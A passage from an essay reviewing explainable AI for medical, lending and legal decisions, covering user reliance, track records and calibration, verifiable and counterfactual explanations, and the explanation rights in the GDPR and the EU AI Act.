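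The paper argues from existing psychology and illustrative cases and reports no experiment of its own. But it points to a weakness in describing the user's choice as strategic. A person who trusts a program too much overestimates p and so underestimates the gain from checking. Even someone who sensibly weighs the time and effort of checking against the expected gain may therefore check far too rarely.

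### Keeping the model in the background

If people rarely go looking for help, a designer can put the model's output where they will see it anyway. Yang, Steinfeld and Zimmerman (2019), in *Unremarkable AI*, did this for the decision to implant a heart pump in some patients with severe heart failure. Many patients die soon after the operation, and a model that predicts survival could help doctors choose whom to operate on. Tools of this kind had mostly failed in hospitals, and earlier fieldwork at three implant centres suggested why. Doctors regarded most patients as textbook cases and saw no need for a computer's help. The senior physicians also made the decisions on ward rounds and in corridors, while nurse practitioners and coordinators used the computers.

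Yang and colleagues designed software that pulls a patient's records into a slide for the team's regular meeting. A small chart in the top right corner shows the predicted chance of survival after an implant and the most likely causes of death. The researchers wanted to slow the decision down "only when necessary". Doctors can glance at the prediction and move on if it matches their view. If it doesn't, everyone in the room can see the conflict, and the senior physicians may feel they should explain their reasoning. A nurse practitioner who disagrees with a surgeon can point to the chart instead of claiming to know better.

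The researchers took the design to three American hospitals, interviewed 17 members of the implant teams, and had a physician present the slide at two hospitals' meetings. No interviewee objected to having a prediction on the slide, and the nurse practitioners and coordinators liked the idea of automatically prepared slides. One hospital's history illustrated production bias. Its record system had four models for predicting outcomes after an implant, but the clinicians had never used them because each required someone to type in all of a patient's data. The hospital had once made that effort for another model, but gave up after a year when two journal articles reported that its predictions were badly off.

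The team did not learn whether the chart slows down the right decisions. The hospitals would not allow slides about current patients, so the team used invented patients, and clinicians were reluctant to decide anything about a patient they had never met. Clinicians also drew opposite conclusions from the same prediction. Some thought it meant an implant was futile, and others thought it meant surgery should happen at once.

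The clinicians also asked where the model came from, whether clinical trials had validated it, and which of the patient's risk factors had driven the prediction. They probably asked partly because the patients were invented, which left little else to discuss. But the question about risk factors was a request for an explanation, and they asked it because they wanted to know what they could treat before operating. People who want the task done will ask for an explanation if they expect it to change what they do. Here that expectation was partly mistaken, because many of the clinicians assumed that the factors behind a prediction also caused the outcome.

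A design like this gets people's attention only when they disagree with the model. If the team and the model make the same mistake, the team moves on to the next patient without noticing it.

### What users want and what they need

Even if all of this accurately describes how users behave, one could object that they need information they don't want. There is evidence that what users want can differ from what helps them. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), tested designs that push people to think before they follow an AI, for instance by making them wait for its explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues report that participants in that study performed best in the conditions they liked and trusted least. Dhaliwal found something similar in the 1990s. Explanations that people opened after receiving the system's advice made their judgements more accurate but did not make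 the system seem more useful to them. When explanations came before the advice, people who read more of them thought more highly of the system but were no more accurate.

Buçinca and colleagues also doubt that people weigh each recommendation, and suggest that users instead develop general rules about when to follow the AI. Forming a rule could be a sensible way to save effort, so this doesn't refute the cost-benefit model. But a physician who forms a rule over a few months of routine cases may then apply it to a case that was worth checking.

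A further problem arises when a mistake harms someone other than the user. In the inequality, B is the value of a right answer to the user. A bank clerk who passes on a wrong refusal may lose nothing even if the applicant loses a house, so it can be rational for the clerk never to check. Carroll and Rosson's office workers mostly wasted their own time, so their choices did not raise this problem.

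The best reply is that an explanation nobody reads doesn't meet anyone's need. A defender of this position can agree that users should check more than they do, and use the theory to find ways to get them to. Designers can make checking easier or put a warning where people will see it. Employers can raise B by holding staff responsible for errors they could have caught. Forcing people to think is another option, but in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment it also made them reject more correct outputs. Builders and auditors can do much of the inspection instead. Examining the model is their task, so production bias encourages them to do it.

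This is a good answer to the demand that every output come with an explanation. It deals less well with the long-term problem that Carroll and Rosson described. A physician who sensibly skips the explanation for each patient may never learn which kinds of image the program tends to get wrong. Hospitals would have to set aside time for learning this, as they do for other training, because physicians with patients waiting have good reason to put it off.

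## The view that users need to know how well a model works, not how

Training of that kind could teach physicians where a program goes wrong without teaching them how it works. Some researchers think users in general don't need to know how a model works. In their view, a physician needs to know how often the model is right, for which patients, and when to doubt it, and can leave understanding the mechanism to engineers.

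### The comparison with drugs

The main argument comes from medicine, where doctors already depend on treatments that nobody can fully explain. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. Lithium has stabilised patients' moods for more than half a century, and researchers are still unsure why. Evidence that patients do better with a drug justifies using it. The best evidence comes from randomised trials, in which researchers randomly assign patients to the drug or an alternative. This makes the groups alike on average, so a large difference in outcomes probably comes from the treatment, however the drug works.

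Plausible explanations, on the other hand, have misled doctors. Surgeons long treated breast cancer with radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. A series of trials eventually showed that the theory was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, which many expected to protect them. More of them developed lung cancer than in the comparison group, more of them died, and the researchers stopped the trial early.

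An explanation attached to a risk score could mislead in the same way, by giving a physician a believable reason to accept a wrong number. Insisting on a readable model also means missing tumours if a less readable one would have caught more. And the alternative to the model is often a doctor's judgement, which can be just as opaque. A physician who adapts a treatment to someone older and sicker than the people in the trials relies on associations built up over years, which colleagues cannot inspect either.

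The comparison with drugs also implies that hospitals should use a model only for decisions on which it has been tested, since a drug is approved only for particular uses. The pneumonia model that scored asthmatics as low-risk was accurate about deaths under usual care, but nobody had tested it for deciding whom to admit. A trial of that use would probably have exposed the fault, but only by harming asthmatics whom doctors sent home, whereas reading the rule exposed it without harming anyone.

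Few models meet the standard that drugs do. A drug trial measures what happens to patients, while most evaluations of models count how often the output matches a known answer. Lehnen and colleagues counted the breast cancers that the mammogram software flagged, but that count doesn't show whether women live longer if their radiologists see the score. *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare*, an editorial from September 2026, lists accurate prediction and benefit to patients among five properties that need separate evidence.

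### Which decisions need a justification

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, argues that the need for an explanation depends on the decision, not on who or what makes it. Parents don't expect a child to justify suddenly dancing, but they do expect a reason if she hits her brother. Software that flags a suspicious card payment doesn't need to explain itself either, because the customer can confirm the payment and the worst result is some annoyance. Robbins also discusses a program that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It detected 93% of cardiac arrests, compared with 73% for human operators, and was 30 seconds faster on average. Robbins would judge it by its accuracy alone.

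But when a decision does need a reason, such as refusing a loan, Robbins doesn't accept a good track record as a substitute. If the best heart surgeon in the world leaves a sponge inside a patient, the surgeon's record doesn't justify leaving it there. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, also denies that accuracy is enough and defends requiring AI to be explainable. Robbins would instead keep machine learning out of decisions that need a reason and use rules written by people.

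The "catch" in Robbins's title is that an explanation helps only someone who already knows which reasons are acceptable. Robbins argues that a lender who knows this could program those reasons directly and would have no use for a learned model. But the lender could still have a use for one, because they may know that debt and income are good reasons, and skin colour a bad one, without knowing how much weight debt should get. A model can learn that from the training data. People can also recognise a bad reason that they would never have thought to list.

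Robbins also places skin cancer detection among the decisions that need no explanation. Dermatologists themselves struggle to describe what a malignant mole looks like, and if the program labels a mole malignant, the patient merely has a biopsy. But if the program wrongly labels it harmless, the patient may go without a biopsy while the cancer keeps growing. The cardiac arrest program has a similar weakness. Robbins mentions in a footnote that operators might come to assume a caller's companion is fine unless the software raises the alarm.

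The mole program is one of the best arguments for track records. It was worse at recognising malignant moles on dark skin, and Robbins points out that an explanation would not have revealed this. The program didn't count skin colour for or against cancer, so the way to find the problem is to measure its accuracy for each group.

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) doubt that current methods of explaining a model's decisions about individual patients will bring the trust, transparency and reduced bias that advocates hope for. They would put the effort into thorough validation instead. Later work on medical images supports them. Harvard researchers tested saliency maps in 2022 and concluded that the maps were not reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions, according to Harvard Catalyst's *Approach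 to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*. Four years later, the review *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* still found such explanations unstable and poorly validated.

This objection applies mainly to explanations that a second program adds afterwards, and it would no longer hold if the methods improved. The comparison with drugs would still hold, because even a perfect account of which associations a model uses doesn't establish that acting on its output helps patients.

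### What pathologists asked for

People about to work with a model ask for something like a track record, though they want more than a single percentage. *Hello AI* (2019), a study from Google, reports interviews with 21 pathologists before, during and after they saw a neural network's predictions about prostate cancer. They asked at the outset for the model's strengths and limitations, its point of view, and what its designers had optimised it for. The reasons for a particular prediction were only a small part of what they wanted.

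The pathologists compared this with what they learn about a colleague they ask for second opinions. They know which standards the colleague applies and how well those fit their own way of diagnosing. If a colleague tends to call doubtful samples cancer, a pathologist will treat that colleague's "cancer" as a reason to look again and will take a "benign" more seriously. The same goes for a model tuned to miss as few cancers as possible, since it will raise more false alarms. Pathologists may therefore need to interpret the results of two models in opposite ways, even if the models have the same overall accuracy.

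The interviews took place in a lab, covered one specialty, and show what pathologists want, which may differ from what would improve their diagnoses. Still, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach reach a compatible conclusion from a broader survey, that for some people and goals, understanding the performance figures or the data may matter more than understanding the model. It is less clear how to present such material. For *Improving Health Professionals’ Onboarding with AI and XAI*, Lee, Choo and Thilarajah (2024) interviewed 12 health professionals and four students because, five years after the Google study, researchers still knew little about how to introduce AI to people without technical training.

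### Where the model fails

An average can hide what the pathologists wanted to know. Suppose a hospital tests a diagnostic model on 1,000 cases.

| Type of case | Number | Right answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 900 | 873 | 97% |
| Rare | 100 | 70 | 70% |
| All | 1,000 | 943 | 94.3% |

The average of 94.3% is correct, but it is slightly too low for common cases and much too high for rare ones. Rare cases make up a tenth of the total but account for 30 of the model's 57 errors. A physician who knows only the average will accept almost every answer, including those for rare cases, where the model is wrong three times in ten.

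In 2019, Bansal and colleagues used the term "error boundary" for the line between the cases a model gets right and those it gets wrong. A user who understands this boundary well can accept the model's answer in the cases it gets right and work out the rest themselves. As with the mammogram software's weak spots, this works only if the user can tell which side of the boundary a case is on.

Users often learn the boundary through experience, so an update can hurt them even if it makes the model more accurate. Suppose physicians in the example accept the model's answers on common cases and examine rare cases themselves, and that they get 90% of the rare ones right. Write a for the model's accuracy on common cases and h for the physicians' accuracy on rare ones. The accuracy of physicians and model together is then

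T = 0.9a + 0.1h = 0.9 × 0.97 + 0.1 × 0.90 = 96.3%.

Now the developer releases a version that is right on 95% of both types. The model's own accuracy rises from 94.3% to 95%. But if physicians keep their habits,

T = 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.90 = 94.5%.

The model's accuracy has improved by 0.7 percentage points, but the team's has fallen by 1.8. The gains are all on rare cases, where physicians ignore the model, and the 18 new errors are all on common cases, where they don't check its answers. Telling physicians about the change would help only partly. If they began to accept every answer, the team would score 95%, which is below where it started, because the old model's errors were mostly on the rare cases, where physicians ignored it. A developer who announces only the new average doesn't tell users where the model has become worse, which is what they most need to know.

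Users can learn where the boundary is through training instead of by making mistakes. Community Jameel's *Automated system teaches users when to collaborate with an AI assistant* describes a programme that MIT researchers developed to teach radiologists this. David Sontag, one of the researchers, suggests that doctors who make treatment decisions with AI might have to complete similar training first. They would presumably have to repeat part of it after each update that moved the boundary.

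### Confidence that fits the case

A model can also attach a confidence figure to each answer, which saves the user from remembering where the boundary lies. The figure is calibrated if it matches the frequency of right answers. Among all answers given with confidence p, a share p should be right:

P(right | confidence = p) = p.

Many models are badly calibrated after training, but engineers can correct this. They collect new cases with known answers, group them by the model's score, and replace each score with how often the predicted outcome occurred in that group. The same method works for risk scores, such as the mammogram software's. About one in twelve women with its top score had cancer, so a calibrated display would show about "8%" instead of "10 out of 10".

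Calibration alone doesn't protect the patient with a rare condition. A model that attached "94.3%" to all 1,000 answers in the example would satisfy the definition exactly, since 94.3% of those answers are right. It would also be useless as a warning. To solve the problem, the model has to separate the two types of case and give about 97% for one and 70% for the other. Engineers therefore need to check calibration within each type as well as overall:

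P(right | confidence = p, type of case) = p.

This second condition fails if the model treats a rare case as an ordinary one. Suppose it reports 97% confidence in every answer. Its confidence is then less than three percentage points too high on average, which may look tolerable, but 27 points too high on rare cases.

Checking this requires data, and there is little on rare cases. The usual formula for sampling error gives a standard error of 0.6 percentage points for accuracy on the 900 common cases and 4.6 points for accuracy on the 100 rare ones, so the true figure for the rare cases could plausibly lie between 61% and 79%. With only ten rare cases in the test, the hospital could learn hardly anything about accuracy on them. Reporting accuracy honestly would mean showing this uncertainty too, but a physician would then have to interpret a range around a percentage while deciding about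 a biopsy.

### How the record reaches users

Developers commonly publish performance figures in a model card, a short document that describes a model's purpose, training data, accuracy and known limits. The FDA's 2024 transparency principles for medical devices recommend disclosing much the same information, but they are not binding.

For a time, the United States went further with predictive tools in electronic health records, such as alerts for sepsis. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies the software that holds these records. Since January 2025, a rule from ONC (2024) has required developers of certified software to give users 31 facts about any predictive tool they supply, including who built and paid for it, which patients it is for, its known risks, how its makers validated it and how well it performs. Certified software supports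 care in more than 96% of American hospitals, according to Health IT Answers' *HHS Finalizes Rule to Advance Health IT Interoperability and Algorithm Transparency*.

The requirement ends on December 28, 2026. In December 2025, ONC proposed dropping it as part of a larger deregulation, and it did so in a final rule this October. Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, reports that ONC removed 14 of the 60 certification criteria instead of the 34 it had proposed, but kept the plan to abolish the model cards.

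According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the cards while caring for patients, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination. Most of the public comments opposed the change. Some commenters replied that the cards' real readers were the hospital staff who choose, buy and monitor software, not clinicians at the bedside. Those staff can still demand the same facts, but now have to negotiate for them in each contract. Many of the tools are also exempt from the FDA's device review, so the agency will not check them in ONC's place.

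Production bias discourages clinicians from reading a model's track record, just as it discourages them from reading an explanation. This is a weakness of the position, because its defenders tend to assume that users will know what the record contains. But even if physicians ignore a card that reports the record, it can still help a hospital committee, which has time to read it, reject a bad product.

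Although the cards failed, physicians might still pay attention to the same facts if they appeared beside the score. A warning such as "right in 70 of 100 similar cases" takes a second to read. The experiment outlined earlier for the pneumonia model, in which one group of physicians would see the track record, could show whether such a warning helps.

### When conditions change

The most serious objection to relying on a track record is that it describes past cases, and the next patient may be different. How strong this objection is depends on what has changed.

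Sometimes only the mix of cases changes. Suppose a specialist hospital adopts the model from the example, and 300 of every 1,000 patients there have a rare condition. The model is as good as before on each type, but its overall accuracy falls to

0.7 × 0.97 + 0.3 × 0.70 = 88.9%.

With a record broken down by type of case, the hospital can put its own proportions into the formula before buying the model. A record that contains only the average would mislead the hospital.

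A change in how well the model performs on a type of case is harder to deal with. A new scanner may produce images unlike those in the training data, or a hospital may start treating a group of patients differently, as in the earlier example where a hospital stopped admitting asthmatics to intensive care. Performance figures from before the change would not show the problem, but an explanation might, if a physician read it and saw why it mattered.

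Defenders of track records reply that hospitals should keep the record up to date. Doctors continue to report side effects after a drug is approved, and hospitals can likewise test a model on their own patients before relying on it, then keep comparing its outputs with what happens later. Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, is for example running a pilot in six states in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. Nonalgorithmic reports that in Texas the software approved 62% of requests, and that approvals rose to 84% after human review. Reviewers therefore approved 22 of every 38 requests that the software had not, or 58%. The software may be designed to pass doubtful requests to people, so some of these reversals may not reflect errors. Even so, a reviewer who knows the figure has good reason to look afresh at every request the software holds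 back.

Such monitoring is easiest where people review the outputs anyway. A physician who trusts a low score and orders no biopsy may not learn for years that the score was wrong. Errors on rare cases also take longer to detect. If a hospital sees ten rare cases a month and the model's accuracy on them drops from 70% to 50%, the model would average five right answers a month instead of seven, a difference that chance could easily produce. The hospital might need several months of cases to be confident that accuracy had changed, and until then physicians could catch the errors only by noticing something wrong in individual cases.

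## The view that users need grounds to check or contest an answer

A physician can notice something wrong in an individual case only by comparing the model's answer with something else, and the fourth view is that products should supply that basis for comparison. One form of the view holds that end-users need a way to check an output when deciding whether to accept it, and the other holds that people affected by a decision need reasons in order to challenge it.

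### When an explanation lets the user check

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation helps someone decide whether to accept an output only to the extent that it lets them check whether the output is correct, with less effort than solving the problem themselves. For a single decision, they think letting the person check the output matters more than showing how the model reached it.

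Fok and Weld's main example is a maze like those in the experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, except that the AI answers whether any route to the exit exists. The user can check a marked route by following it, which is much quicker than solving the maze. Fok and Weld compare this to NP-complete problems in computer science, whose solutions may take exponentially long to find but are quick to check. One such problem is to colour the points of a network with three colours so that no two connected points match. Anyone can check a proposed colouring by looking once at each connection.

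Their contrasting example is a film review that an AI wrongly classifies as positive. The AI highlights the phrases that influenced it most, including praise for the special effects, but the reviewer ends by calling the film terrible. Even if the highlights show exactly what the model used, the user can't rely on them to confirm that the review is positive, because the decisive sentence could be anywhere in the text. The user has to read the whole review, which was the original task.

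Highlighting can work for other questions. If a user asks where Albert Einstein was born, and the AI answers "Ulm" and highlights the sentence giving his birthplace in a trusted encyclopaedia, the user can confirm the answer at a glance. Users can also check a chatbot's answer by opening a link to its source.

In the cost-benefit model described earlier, users check an output when the expected gain outweighs the effort. The maze experiments mainly concerned the effort, while Fok and Weld's argument also concerns the gain. Reading a few highlighted words takes almost no effort, but readers gain nothing if it doesn't make them more likely to be right.

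When users can verify answers, even a poor model is useful. Let a be the model's accuracy and h the person's accuracy when working alone. Someone who accepts every right answer and solves the remaining problems unaided will have an accuracy of

T = a + (1 − a)h,

provided the problems the model gets wrong are no harder for people than the others. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that sorts images into 1,000 classes and is right only 10% of the time. A person who is right 80% of the time alone would reach 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82% with its help. Without a way to check, that person should ignore the AI.

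Fok and Weld tested their claim against 29 combinations of study and task from earlier experiments, looking for cases where people working with an AI did better than either the people or the AI alone. This happened in all five cases where they judged that the explanation allowed verification, but in only three of the other 24. In those three, people also did better when they saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence. The pattern fits their claim well, but five cases are few, and Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the results were published. Their claim is also too strict according to decision theory, since information can improve decisions on average without settling any single case.

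Users can often verify only part of an answer. If a marked route crosses a wall, they can tell that the route fails, but the maze may still have a solution. If the question is which of three exits is closest, a route to the recommended exit doesn't show how far away the other two are. Fok and Weld expect that showing the shortest route to each exit would help. Users could then compare the lengths, though they would still have to trust that each route was the shortest available.

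In medicine, a highlight is more likely to help a physician spot a mistake than confirm an answer. If a model diagnoses lung cancer and highlights a mark outside the lung, the physician has good reason to distrust the diagnosis. But a model can also be wrong for a plausible reason, as with the film review, or right for a bad one. A physician who rejects a diagnosis because the model's reason is bad may be rejecting a correct one, and still has to examine the patient from scratch. An older X-ray of the same patient would help the physician more than the highlight does.

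Users cannot verify some outputs at the time they need them. Suppose two people with identical records apply for loans, the model predicts that both will repay, and one later defaults. The loan officer could not have learned from any explanation which one would default. If overreliance means accepting a wrong output, the officer relied on the model properly in one case and too much in the other, with no way to tell the cases apart. Fok and Weld therefore prefer to judge reliance by whether people follow the model when they should expect it to be more accurate than they are. That expectation has to come from something like a track record, so where users cannot check an output, this view depends on the previous one.

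### Evidence for and against a hypothesis

A user who checks a recommendation still starts from the model's answer. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposed starting from the user's own hypotheses instead. In this approach, which Miller calls evaluative AI, the system gives evidence for and against each hypothesis and need not recommend anything. A physician who suspects that a shadow is an old scar could ask for the evidence for and against that, then for the evidence for and against cancer.

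Designs that make people weigh evidence are meant to make them less likely to fix on the first answer they see. Fok and Weld point out that these designs can take more time and effort, which production bias gives users a reason to avoid. Miller accepts that recommendations may still be better in some settings, such as when an organisation makes decisions at scale.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built a version of this using a measure called weight of evidence. In its standard form, the weight that a piece of evidence e gives to a hypothesis h is

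w(h : e) = log [P(e | h) / P(e | not h)].

It is positive if the evidence is more common when the hypothesis is true, and negative if it is less common. If the pieces of evidence are independent of each other, both when h is true and when it is false, their weights add up:

log-odds of h after the evidence = log-odds of h before + Σ w(h : eᵢ).

Suppose that 10% of patients with a certain type of shadow have cancer, so the odds are 1 to 9. This patient's shadow has a spiky edge, which is four times as common with cancer as without, giving a weight of log 4 = +1.39. But it hasn't grown in two years, which is a fifth as common with cancer as without, giving a weight of log 0.2 = −1.61. The odds become 1/9 × 4 × 1/5 = 0.089, a probability of about 8%. A physician who saw only "8%" would think little had changed from 10%. If the physician also saw the two weights, they would know the result depends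 heavily on the shadow not having grown, and could check the old X-ray.

In Le and colleagues' experiments, people made more accurate decisions when they were given evidence for and against their hypotheses than when they were given a recommendation or just an explanation. They also relied less on the AI, and were slightly more likely to underuse it than people who received recommendations. The results favour Miller's proposal, although they come from one implementation.

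The evidence is only as good as the data the weights come from. A system trained on the pneumonia records would present asthma as evidence that a patient will survive. The physician would at least see this and could object, whereas a display of only the factors that raise risk would leave asthma out.

### What would have changed the decision

A rejected loan applicant is in a different position from the physician because the bank has already acted on the output. The applicant wants to know whether the refusal was justified and what to do about it. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed telling such people how the facts would have had to differ for the result to change. They discuss using these explanations to understand a decision, to contest it and to alter future decisions. A program can find a counterfactual by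 trying different inputs and observing the output, without anyone examining the model's internal workings.

If the applicant's details are x, the model's score is f(x), and the bank approves scores of at least t, the program looks for the closest set of details x′ that would have succeeded:

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≥ t,

where d measures how far apart two sets of details are.

Consider a bank that uses a very simple model,

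score = 20 + income − 2 × debts + 2 × years in current job,

with income and debts in thousands of euros, and approves scores of 60 or more. An applicant earns €40,000, owes €5,000 and has been in her job for a year. Her score is 20 + 40 − 10 + 2 = 52, so she needs another 8 points. To compare changes in euros with changes in years, the bank divides each change by the typical difference between applicants, which is €10,000 for income, €4,000 for debts and three years for time in a job.

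| What would have had to differ | New score | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Income of €48,000 instead of €40,000 | 60 | 8/10 = 0.80 |
| Debts of €1,000 instead of €5,000 | 60 | 4/4 = 1.00 |
| Five years in the job instead of one | 60 | 4/3 = 1.33 |

The program would report that she would have got the loan with an income of €48,000. All three statements in the table are true, and the program shows her this one because of how the bank measures distance. At a bank whose applicants' incomes typically differ by only €6,000, the distance for income would be 8/6 = 1.33, and the program would show her the statement about her debts instead.

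Suppose she repaid €4,000 last month but the bank hasn't updated its records. She could spot the error from the statement about debts, but not from the one about income. An applicant who wants to contest a decision may therefore need several counterfactuals, including some that are not the closest.

Even a correct counterfactual may be of little practical use. Suppose four more years in her job or a 20% pay rise would have changed a user's result. She can't gain four years by next month, and the pay rise is probably not up to her. The program that generates counterfactuals could consider only features that people can change, which would make its advice more practical. But it would then leave out features such as age, and if her age had counted against her, that might be her best ground for a complaint.

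A change that raises her score also may not make her more likely to repay. If her brother lends her €4,000 to pay off the debt on her record, she reaches 60 points but owes as much as before. Even reducing her total debt might not help if low debt in the training data was a sign of steady habits rather than a cause of repayment. Lipton's borrowers likewise raised their credit scores without becoming more likely to repay, by requesting higher credit limits. A bank that gives her this advice and then approves the loan may be lending her money she can't repay. The bank may also retrain the model before she applies again, so that the same details no longer earn her 60 points.

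### Explaining a model as people explain themselves

People who refuse applications give reasons, and nobody expects them to explain what happened in their brains. Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, argues that everyday reasons like these are often enough for machine decisions too. If a town council bans tall buildings, brain scans of its members would be useless to residents. Residents want to know that the majority wished to protect the town's recreational areas and believed the ban would do so.

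Zerilli relies on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means treating something as a rational agent with beliefs and desires when this helps to predict it. For example, we can predict a chess computer's moves more easily by assuming that it wants to win than by tracing its electronics. In Zerilli's account, the patterns a model has learned, such as "snow in the picture indicates a wolf", play the same part in an explanation as a person's beliefs would. Zerilli doesn't claim that the model literally believes anything.

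One argument for this approach, from Zerilli, is that models and people should meet the same standard unless there is some special reason to treat them differently. A model that scores prisoners for parole does a job that people used to do, and both neural networks and brains are too complex for anyone to follow step by step.

Zerilli also argues that such explanations are useful for judging a decision because they are short enough to understand and let people predict what the model would do with other inputs. These predictions test the explanation, because if the stated reasons did produce the decision, they should produce the same result again. Zerilli would require the predictions to be at least as accurate as those people could make from the reasons human officials give. If a prisoner learned that a parole model associates Hispanic heritage, and having a sibling with a conviction for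 union picketing, with a high risk of crime, that would be enough to challenge the score in court without knowing the network's weights.

Zerilli accepts that some cases need more. Engineers repairing a fault need to understand the mechanism. And if a model relies on a surprising pattern that nobody can explain, people may know the reasons for its output and still be unable to tell whether those reasons are good.

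The approach is weakest when an explanation predicts a model's scores well but names the wrong factor. Zerilli considers a model that uses criminal history and age, which are correlated with race, but not race itself. An explanation that cited race might predict the model's scores accurately. Zerilli calls such an explanation misleading "in some measure" but still valuable, because it would draw attention to the correlation. A prisoner who relied on it to contest a score could have trouble, though, because the authorities could truthfully reply that race was not an input. The parity argument also overlooks that people can question an official further and that a model may repeat the same mistake in thousands of cases.

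### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them, and European courts have had to decide how much a company must reveal. In the case behind *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), which the Court of Justice of the EU decided in 2025, a mobile phone operator refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her creditworthiness insufficient. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain data about her equal weight, and sent her a score that suggested her credit was very good.

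A court in Vienna appointed an expert, who thought the company should let the woman check its explanation by disclosing the formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule over a year. The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice what the GDPR required.

The Court of Justice ruled that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied to her data. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough. For credit profiles like hers, the judges said, a national court could accept an account of how far different data would have changed the result (a counterfactual explanation). They said the right is meant to let people contest a decision, which they can't do effectively without understanding the reasons for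 it.

Austrian law had generally denied people access to information that would reveal a trade secret, and the judges ruled that a country may not make this a general rule. A company that claims secrecy must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. The person may therefore have to rely on an official to check part of the explanation.

The EU's AI Act adds rules for systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including assessing people's creditworthiness, as Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* notes. Annex I covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

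Article 13 requires makers to design high-risk systems so that the organisations using them can interpret the output, and to supply instructions covering the system's purpose, accuracy, known limits and foreseeable risks. Article 14 requires a design that lets the people overseeing the system understand its limits, guard against trusting it too readily, and disregard or override its output.

The European Commission's *Article 86* gives affected persons a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The organisation that made the decision must provide these explanations. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person believes harm their health, safety or fundamental rights. It covers most of the systems in Annex III and none of those in Annex I.

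The EU postponed much of this in July 2026, shortly before the rules for Annex III were due to take effect. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) contains the new dates.

| Who receives the information | What they can expect | Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| The organisation using the system | Instructions on its purpose, accuracy, limits and risks | AI Act, Article 13 | 2 December 2027 for Annex III; 2 August 2028 for Annex I |
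| The people who oversee it | A design that lets them understand, question and override it | AI Act, Article 14 | The same dates |
| A person affected by a decision based on its output | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | AI Act, Article 86 | 2 August 2026, but see below |
| A person subject to a solely automated decision | The procedure and principles actually applied to their data | GDPR, Article 15 | Already in force |

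The amendment did not postpone Article 86, so the article applies from the Act's general date of 2 August 2026. But the right it grants applies only to systems classed as high-risk, and the classification rules for Annex III don't take effect until December 2027. It is doubtful whether anyone can use the right before then. Systems already on the market by December 2027 are exempt until their makers significantly change the design, although makers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A refused applicant may therefore have to rely on the GDPR for some time.

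The organisation and the affected person receive different information under these rules. A bank, for example, learns how the system performs in general, while the applicant gets an account of one decision. Neither Article 86 nor the GDPR ruling clearly entitles her to know how often the model is wrong about people like her. The European consumer organisation BEUC wants to narrow this gap. Its *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that an explanation should reveal enough for people to recognise biased data or missing human oversight, so that they know whether to complain.

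A patient may get less information than the applicant. Software that reads mammograms is a medical device, and Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* confirms that such devices have until August 2028 to comply with the Act. The hospital will then receive the maker's instructions, but Article 86 doesn't cover the patient. The GDPR right will rarely help, because a physician usually makes the final decision.

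### Where the two forms conflict

A loan officer who wants to check a refusal and an applicant who wants to contest it may need incompatible explanations. Fok and Weld argue that, for a single decision, an explanation can be useful to the person deciding even if it doesn't reflect how the model produced its answer. People often reach an answer by intuition and justify it afterwards, and others can still check the justification. Suppose the model refuses an applicant mainly because of her postcode, and a second program then finds that she has missed several loan payments. The officer can look up the payments and conclude that the refusal was sound.

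For the applicant, this would be a bad explanation. The Court of Justice requires an account of the principles actually applied, and she may have grounds to contest the use of her postcode. If the bank told her only about the missed payments, she would never find out that her postcode was used. A faithful counterfactual, such as "you would have got the loan at a different address", would serve her much better, but it wouldn't help the officer judge whether she will repay.

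Under Miller's proposal, the officer weighs the evidence and reaches a conclusion, so the decision is no longer solely automated and the applicant may lose her right to an explanation under the GDPR. Article 86 of the EU AI Act could still apply if the officer relied on the system's output. But the reasons she would then be entitled to are largely the officer's, and the system's role is harder to describe when it made no recommendation.

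The bank could give the officer and the applicant different explanations. But if it also relies on the officer to oversee the model, as Article 14 envisages, the officer needs the faithful explanation too, because someone who has seen only the missed payments has no reason to suspect that the postcode played a part.

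## Whether users want explanations and use them

The loan officer can learn what role the postcode played only by reading the explanation, so it matters whether users want the information they ought to have and whether they look at it. Some researchers have asked people what they would like to know, and others have recorded what people do while working. Together, these studies show that people ask for far more information than they use.

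### What people say they want

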